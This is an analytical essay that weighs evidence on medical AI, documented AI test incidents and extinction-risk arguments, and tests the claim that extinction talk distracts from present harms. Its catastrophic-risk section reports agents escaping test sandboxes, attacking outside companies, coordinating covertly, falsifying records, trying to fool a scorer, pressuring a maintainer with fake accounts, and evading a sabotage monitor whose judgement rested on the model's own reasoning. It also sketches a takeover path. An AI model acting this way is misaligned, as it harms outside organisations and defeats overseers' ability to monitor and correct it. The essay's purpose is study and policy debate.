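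A chatbot can also avoid missing emergencies by treating too many people as urgent. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Mistral Large recognised all 28 emergencies but gave the right level of urgency in only 21 of the other 84 cases. ChatGPT Health also made some mistakes of this kind. It sent none of the patients without an emergency to the emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew, but it told 64 per cent of those who only needed rest to do more, such as book an appointment.

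### Doctors and wrong advice

Medical training does not guarantee that doctors will use a language model well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some of them randomly assigned access to a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have disregarded much of its good advice.

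Doctors can also accept bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025 and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

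Doctors who got unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those. Every doctor in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so the result shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice but does not show whether doctors do worse with AI than without it. The trial also planted errors in half of the cases, which would be an unusually high error rate for a real tool.

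Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

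Citations made the doctors less cautious when CORA was wrong. Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying because hospitals might reasonably tell doctors to check an AI system's sources as a safeguard.

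Chanda and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how unreliable an adviser could be and still help. The doctors were wrong 29.2 per cent of the time before they saw CORA's answer. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they abandoned their own answer 35.4 per cent of the time. If a model errs at a rate *e*, whatever the doctor thinks, its benefits and harms balance when

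0.292 × 0.643 × (1 − *e*) = 0.708 × 0.354 × *e*,

which gives *e* ≈ 0.43. If every answer came with a source that seemed to support it, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.33. The true limits are probably lower, because doctors and models tend to find the same cases hard. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equal, though a missed melanoma matters more than a misnamed rash. And since the study had no group that simply looked at the questions twice, some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

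### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who work with AI might also get worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and an AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In Poland in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced such a program.

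*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before their clinics had the AI program, and in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4 per cent) done without it afterwards. If AI caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of those 648 patients that they would previously have found. But the study used existing records and had no control group. Once the clinics had the program, doctors may have examined a different mix of patients without it, and the season or some other change could also have affected the rate.

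*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was planned in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

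| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seemed to keep some of the improvement afterwards, but this remaining gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. The researchers found no sign that either group had lost skill. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

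The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the range of plausible results includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and the smallest plausible fall in Poland was 1.6 percentage points. Any loss would matter less in a clinic that uses AI for every examination, at least until the program breaks down or the doctor changes jobs.

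In randomised trials, doctors have repeatedly detected more adenomas while using AI, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*. Many of the extra growths are tiny, and nobody yet knows whether finding them prevents deaths from cancer. Doctors using AI also remove 39 per cent more of a usually harmless kind of polyp, which adds cost and worry without preventing cancer.

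### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that medical AI helps comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, a program rated each scan's risk, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them, as Lund University explains. The program cut the reading work by 44 per cent and helped radiologists find 29 per cent more cancers without more false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

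Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers isn't always good. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in January, gives those results. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

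With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than the usual method, and it did. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a real difference of this size. Showing an effect on deaths from breast cancer would probably take even more women, or many more years.

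Breast screening also produces mostly false alarms. The *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Together with the cancer rates, this implies that for every 1,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found cancer in about six and wrongly recalled about 15. Around 30 per cent of the positive results were therefore right, not much better than the best sepsis alerts. But a woman with a positive scan goes for further tests, and she is screened only once every year or two, while Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

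Charities and public bodies paid for the trial, so its funding gives little reason for suspicion. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the result applies to AI that assists radiologists. It doesn't show that a program could safely read scans alone, or that a different program would do as well in another country.

### Primary care in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model called AI Consult to check clinicians' decisions during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed visit records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

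OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, ran the study with Penda, so both had an interest in a good result. Outside reviewers help with this, but they mostly had to judge care from written notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which could make the care look better than it was. Patients' reports of whether they had recovered did not clearly differ between the two groups.

Penda's experience before the study partly explains its success. An earlier system of fixed rules could not handle the variety of patients, and the first version of the AI tool needed changes so that it would interrupt clinicians at important moments without exhausting them with alerts. Without similar adjustments, Epic's model can still fail even if it is more accurate than before.

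### From accuracy to patients' health

MASAI's result deserves more weight than those of studies with more alarming findings because the trial had both real patients and a control group. The Michigan study involved real patients but had no group treated without the model, and the controlled study by Bean and colleagues included no patients. MASAI also measured an outcome for the women after their scans, rather than only whether a doctor or a program agreed with an answer key.

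By that standard, AI has clearly helped in Swedish breast screening, where it found more cancers with less work, though nobody has yet shown that it saves lives. It probably helps in colonoscopy, at least for less experienced doctors, and the fall in errors in Nairobi is promising. The case for harm to patients rests mainly on the Polish study, which the Norwegian trial failed to confirm. Experiments with written cases show convincingly that bad advice misleads doctors, but not how often this happens on a ward. Nobody has shown whether the new version of Epic's sepsis alert makes patients better or worse off. Older chatbots did members of the public little good compared with a search engine, and newer ones remain largely untested with real users.

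People who want documented failures to come first can cite many errors in medical AI, but few patients shown by a controlled study to be worse off. Researchers have rarely looked for such patients, so the small number is weak evidence of safety. A single rule for all medical AI would be as crude as one for all driverless cars. If a health service refused to use AI in breast screening because chatbots misjudge emergencies, it would give up a tested benefit to avoid a risk from a different product.

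## How much of the case for catastrophic risk is still speculative

Part of the case for catastrophic risk now rests on incidents and failure rates, much as the case about cars and hospitals does. In 2026 several companies reported that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests, and researchers now measure how often models break rules to finish a task. The argument for putting documented failures first assumes that nobody has comparable evidence for the extinction scenarios, which was fair when the best-known illustration of misalignment was a story about a paperclip machine.

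### Models that broke out of tests

The attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to work alone and offline to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. In July 2026, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research network.

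OpenAI concluded that its models had been misaligned. It blamed their tendency to cheat for better scores, persist with impossible tasks, communicate without authorisation and adopt one another's goals. It also blamed itself for running the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

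In Mitchell's account, engineers could have stopped the model at any time had they been watching. But in late May, about six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team did see an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed. That is discouraging for anyone who expects people to act on warning signs before a catastrophe.

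OpenAI let three outside researchers examine part of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out the hidden codes, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any code they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

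The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. A contractor had accidentally left the tests connected to the internet, and Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after finding a fourth case.

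In the worst of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had acted recklessly and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company called the four incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment, because the models had pursued only their assigned tasks, had not worked together and had not tried to hide what they did.

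Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as bad, but in most of those runs the model showed no sign of having reached the internet. A better measure of exposure is the set of about 141,000 hacking tests that Anthropic searched first because it thought Claude could have got online in them. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 20,000. The true rate would be higher if many of those tests had no open connection.

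Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those of the other companies. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (The Star, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, a firm that tests models for it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May and stopped once it had identified them as real. Irregular ran that test too, and told Sabin that the same security problems had led to incidents with other laboratories' models. Because these incidents involved one contractor, they are poor evidence of how often tests expose real systems in general, but they are better evidence about the models, since models from several developers used a connection they were not supposed to have.

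Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports that in an incident of its own in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). The incident caused no real-world harm.

All of these cases are documented failures in the ordinary sense. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, attributes Anthropic's cases to a malfunction, as it might a fault in a car. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has recorded 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. But none of the companies reported an injury, so judged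 by the harm done so far, the crash in Tempe was worse than all of these cases combined.

### How often models break the rules

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope, whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some hacking tests. More capable models did not consistently try more or less often. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

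Models also differed in how they cheated. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems outside the exercise, and some probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, so AISI infers that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. That suggests developers can reduce it, but AISI warns that this may not be easy, because the behaviour has persisted since researchers reported it more than a year ago.

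After its incidents, Anthropic tested eight of its models in two kinds of simulation. In one, the model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted targets. In the other, it could finish its work only by leaving its *sandbox*, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs in which the model tried to leave its sandbox |
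|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have mostly become rarer, but severely harmful actions have not clearly declined. Anthropic partly attributes Mythos 5's poor results to its choice between two versions of the model. One was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without those exercises more usable, and its safety scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake. Uber made a similar tradeoff when it removed the second employee from its test cars.

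The software that ran the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages do not describe ordinary use. They also vary by test. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the hacking exercises.

A model can also score zero because a test has too few runs to catch a rare behaviour. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face case, and none of the eight models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38 per cent of runs, with a margin of error from 26 to 52 per cent, which is consistent with about 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, then by the rule of three, zero attacks is still consistent with a true rate of up to 6 per cent. In the real incident, about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched joined the attack, or a few per cent at most. A test of 50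 runs could easily miss a tendency of that size.

A more basic difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In every run where Anthropic's models did severe harm, the situation was fake and their reasoning treated it as fake in some way, which leaves open whether they would behave better in reality. However, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

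Recognising a test could also make a model look safer than it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that test awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. Anthropic has published little about whether test awareness makes the model behave better or worse. A low rate of bad behaviour in a newer model may therefore mean that the model is safer, that it recognises tests, or some of both.

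Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the model's biased reading of the evidence and found no single cause. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was simulated, which was true in training. Cheating has a clearer link to training. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and that the training had rewarded the cheating. This supports the long-standing worry that training can teach a model to get high marks by whatever means work. Such a model might behave well only where it expected someone to check, so its test results would be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

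### Reliability failure or misalignment

A model that attacks a real company to finish an exercise is both unreliable and misaligned, because it fails to do what it should and uses means its developers did not intend. AISI defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including staying within its limits, so by that definition a misaligned model is also unreliable. Testers can express the fault as a failure rate, as they would for a faulty brake.

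Failures differ in whether better information would have prevented them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It had identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is fairly close to an ordinary error, like Uber's software classifying a pedestrian as a vehicle. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real, and stronger evidence hardly changed what it did, so a mistake about the facts explains little of its failure.

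The difference affects which safeguards will work. When Anthropic's researchers blocked Mythos 5's actions in a rerun, the model often tried similar actions by another route, though its variations were simple. Uber's car did not try to bypass its brakes. Anthropic's sabotage monitor, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Butler and Finelli warned that backup programs tend to fail together because programmers make similar mistakes, but in this case the model's output caused the monitor to fail.

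The line between the two camps is therefore less clear than either suggests. Reckless agents have a failure rate and known remedies, so people who want engineers to fix measured failures first have good reason to include them. Those who fear a takeover can't count every break-in as a step towards one, because a model that attacks the wrong company after a mix-up over names has not shown any hidden aim.

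### A sceptical claim from November 2025

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines the usual extinction scenario, in which AI improves itself, becomes superintelligent and is lethally misaligned. The paper, dated 30 November 2025, found that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resists correction. A year later, part of that claim needs revising.

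The incidents of 2026 do not contradict the claim about self-improvement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not to build a better model. This is very different from the open-ended, autonomous process that El Louadi had in mind. People also still controlled the training. OpenAI paused part of it after the attack, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

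"Strategic awareness" is a vague term, but the agents in that attack showed something like it. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others, and agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They planned around an overseer, though this was only an automated scorer.

Nobody has observed lethal misalignment. Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the specific faults seen in its incidents, but it considers making far more powerful models safe an unsolved problem.

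El Louadi acknowledges that progress could still accelerate, but he argues that 60 years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. For most of those years, no computer could write a useful program by itself, so they provide hardly any evidence about whether an explosion is possible. He also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But gains on any exam must shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

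Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (July 2025) has held up less well. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, and that models do nothing unless people tell them to. People had told OpenAI's agents to hack something, but the agents hacked Hugging Face without being told to. The commentary was more careful about misalignment, calling it a real problem that deserved continued research, though it ranked other risks as more urgent.

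### From a broken rule to extinction

The 2026 incidents cover only the beginning of the extinction scenario. To wipe out humanity, AI systems would also have to keep control of computers while their developers tried to remove them, gain the means to kill billions of people, use those means, and leave no survivors. Nobody has observed any of these steps. The closest case relates to the first step. After OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that agents were misusing in early July, other agents found new ways onto the internet the same day, but OpenAI shut the activity down later that month.

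Marcus complained that nobody explains convincingly how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Some people reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. The comparison assumes too much, because chess players start with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start out dependent on people for electricity and repairs.

A more detailed reply describes a takeover that begins inside an AI company. Agents set up a hidden foothold, interfere with the systems meant to detect them, and recruit newer models as the company hands over more of its work, while governments and armies come to depend on the same models. Parts of the opening have precedents, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and tried to falsify records, but the later stages have none. Even if the whole story is plausible, it explains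 how AI might gain power but not why or how everyone would then die.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody would give a machine great power before it had done smaller jobs well. The incidents weaken this argument, because the agents took access that nobody had given them. But the incidents also support their view that control is an engineering problem. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI had those controls but did not use them in the test, much as Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic brakes.

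Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. The evidence about Mythos 5 counts against this, because the model could describe an attack as harmful to real people and attacked anyway. Franzen's other points are stronger. He expects people to have comparably powerful AI systems on their side, and he worries more about humans using AI to kill one another, which doesn't require misalignment.

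AISI argues that even if models cheat no more often than they do now, each instance could do more damage as they become more capable. A model that breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks may produce a false test score today and disable a hospital network later. This concern does not depend on the whole case for extinction risk, and it supports preparing for catastrophes well short of extinction, though the size of the future damage is still a prediction.

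### What the forecasts rest on

Insiders have nevertheless put numbers on the whole sequence. Franzen notes that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade was personal, and Ball's question about how he arrived at it is still a good one. Franzen also reports that a few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. The Hugging Face attack makes such a takeover easier to imagine, since the agents got through more than one company's defences, but it does not support his timetable. Control of the internet is also not the same as extinction.

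Surveys of experts often cover questions other than extinction risk. Brookings cites a poll of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Some people have used this result to play down extinction risk, but it concerns only one technical route to general intelligence, and the respondents answered before any of the 2026 incidents.

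A simple calculation shows why estimates of extinction differ so much. Suppose that people accept that models sometimes break out of their limits, and that the four further conditions must all be met. If each has the same chance *c*, given that the earlier ones have been met, then

chance of extinction = *c*⁴.

Hubinger's 10 per cent corresponds to a *c* of about 56 per cent. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave 3 per cent, or a *c* of about 42 per cent, and the skilled forecasters gave 0.38 per cent, or a *c* of about 25 per cent. Hubinger's total is 26 times the forecasters', but he only has to be a little over twice as confident about each condition to reach it. The real gap is wider, because his figure covers ten years and theirs runs to 2100. The conditions are surely not equally likely, and there may be other routes to extinction, but modest differences in judgement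 would still multiply into a large difference in the total.

After the incidents of 2026, someone who had given even odds that models would ever break out and attack outsiders should treat that as certain. If they change nothing else in the calculation, their estimate of extinction doubles from 0.38 per cent to 0.76 per cent, which is still far below Hubinger's figure. The rest of the disagreement is about conditions that nobody has observed. If forecasters published a separate figure for each condition, critics such as Ball could at least see which ones to question.

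## Whether attention to one risk takes it from the other

The third premise of the argument for putting documented failures first is that concern about one risk takes attention and resources from the other. Joy Buolamwini has said that playing up hypothetical existential harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention", and many critics make the same *distraction claim*. Some people who fear extinction make a *reverse distraction claim*, that arguing about present harms draws attention away from the larger danger.

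Money and attention are limited, but that alone doesn't mean that attention to one risk takes it from the other. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on catastrophic-risk research, with $5 million from new donors, $4 million from its climate programme and $1 million from a project on hospital software. Only a tenth of the money comes from work on documented failures. Richards and colleagues gave one of the few explanations of how distraction might happen. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. But they expected attention to be drawn away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises.

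### Four supposed effects of talking about extinction

Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the distraction claim as an argument that they could check. Its first premise lists four effects of talking about extinction:

- more hype about AI and more investment in it;
- technology executives who dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation;
- AI companies that steer public discussion towards future risks;
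- politicians who write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index. This fits Marcus's claim that predictions of doom enrich the laboratories. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, six months before the extinction statement, and Swoboda and colleagues think its success explains both the investment and the fear. Nobody seems to have tested Marcus's claim directly, for example by comparing what investors committed after prominent warnings with what they committed after new products. Even if Marcus is right, the laboratories' gains didn't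 necessarily come at the expense of hospitals or road safety agencies.

Executives are prominent in policy debates too, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to their wealth and power. They point out that tobacco and energy executives also had great influence and usually played risks down. The comparison could equally support the critics, because it is unusual for an industry to advertise the danger of its own product, and it is reasonable to ask what it gains by doing so.

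Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies steer discussion towards future risks. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Later that year, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which looks more like an attempt to keep all risks quiet than to draw attention to future ones. But these are only two examples, and a count of the risks companies raise in speeches and lobbying would be more informative.

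Much of this evidence shows only that present harms still get attention. A critic can accept that and still believe these harms would get more attention if nobody mentioned extinction risk. Testing this requires comparing people who have heard about extinction risk with similar people who have not.

### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made this comparison in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

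One group read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with its opening text. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

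The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent standard by luck.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p |
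|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
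| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Most rose slightly, though usually by no more than chance could explain. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. After adjustment, that result is just short of significance at the 5 per cent level.

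Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found no drop. Its margin of error allows a drop of only about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The average drop across Studies 2 and 3, weighted equally, is about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. Half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so there could be a real effect limited to Britain, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

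The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not immediately make people care less about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about budgets, because participants can rate every risk as highly as they like, while a ministry has to divide limited money among its programmes. Participants also read the headlines only once, whereas news coverage can last for months. The present harms that worried people most were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses, which are very different from missed sepsis cases and cars that fail to detect pedestrians.

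Participants rated existential outcomes as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact. Anyone comparing numbers of deaths would be expected to rate the impact of existential outcomes much higher, so the ratings are probably a poor guide to what people would want a government to do first.

Narayanan used to accept the distraction claim. In response to the study, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that lobby governments, and he thought neither worry had come true.

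### Making people choose

Researchers can avoid the problem with ratings by making people choose between messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

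Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want stronger rules on AI, including rules against catastrophe. Their result was inconvenient for campaigners who lead with extinction, which makes it somewhat easier to trust. But the method measures only which messages people prefer, not whether hearing one makes them care less about another. A theme can also come last and still persuade many people. None of the themes was about medical errors or car crashes.

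Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides among young people who had confided in chatbots. If the timing is a guide, these reports did more to interest the public in regulation than two years of warnings about extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction had captured the public's attention.

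### Opinion after September 2026

Coxon's resignation exposed the public to far more talk of extinction than five headlines would. On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55 per cent in March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

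A fall of two points is within the usual sampling error, so the scare apparently did little to reduce worry about everyday harm. Quinnipiac did not ask about survival in March, so nobody can tell from these polls how much fear of extinction rose.

Most people also don't put extinction first when they have to choose. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Asking how "concerned" people are can also mislead, because a person may mean that extinction would be terrible without thinking it likely.

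Other polls suggest that fears about AI tend to rise together. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

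In one exception, YouGov found that fear of extinction rose after March 2025 while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. But the share who were very concerned about particular effects of AI rose slightly over the same period, so people had not simply exchanged one worry for the other.

Politics may explain some of the movement. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In its latest poll, the figures are 61 and 44 per cent. Fortune reports that Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too fast and that limiting its environmental harm is important. Liberals, whose fear of extinction has grown, therefore also seem to worry more than conservatives about at least one present harm.

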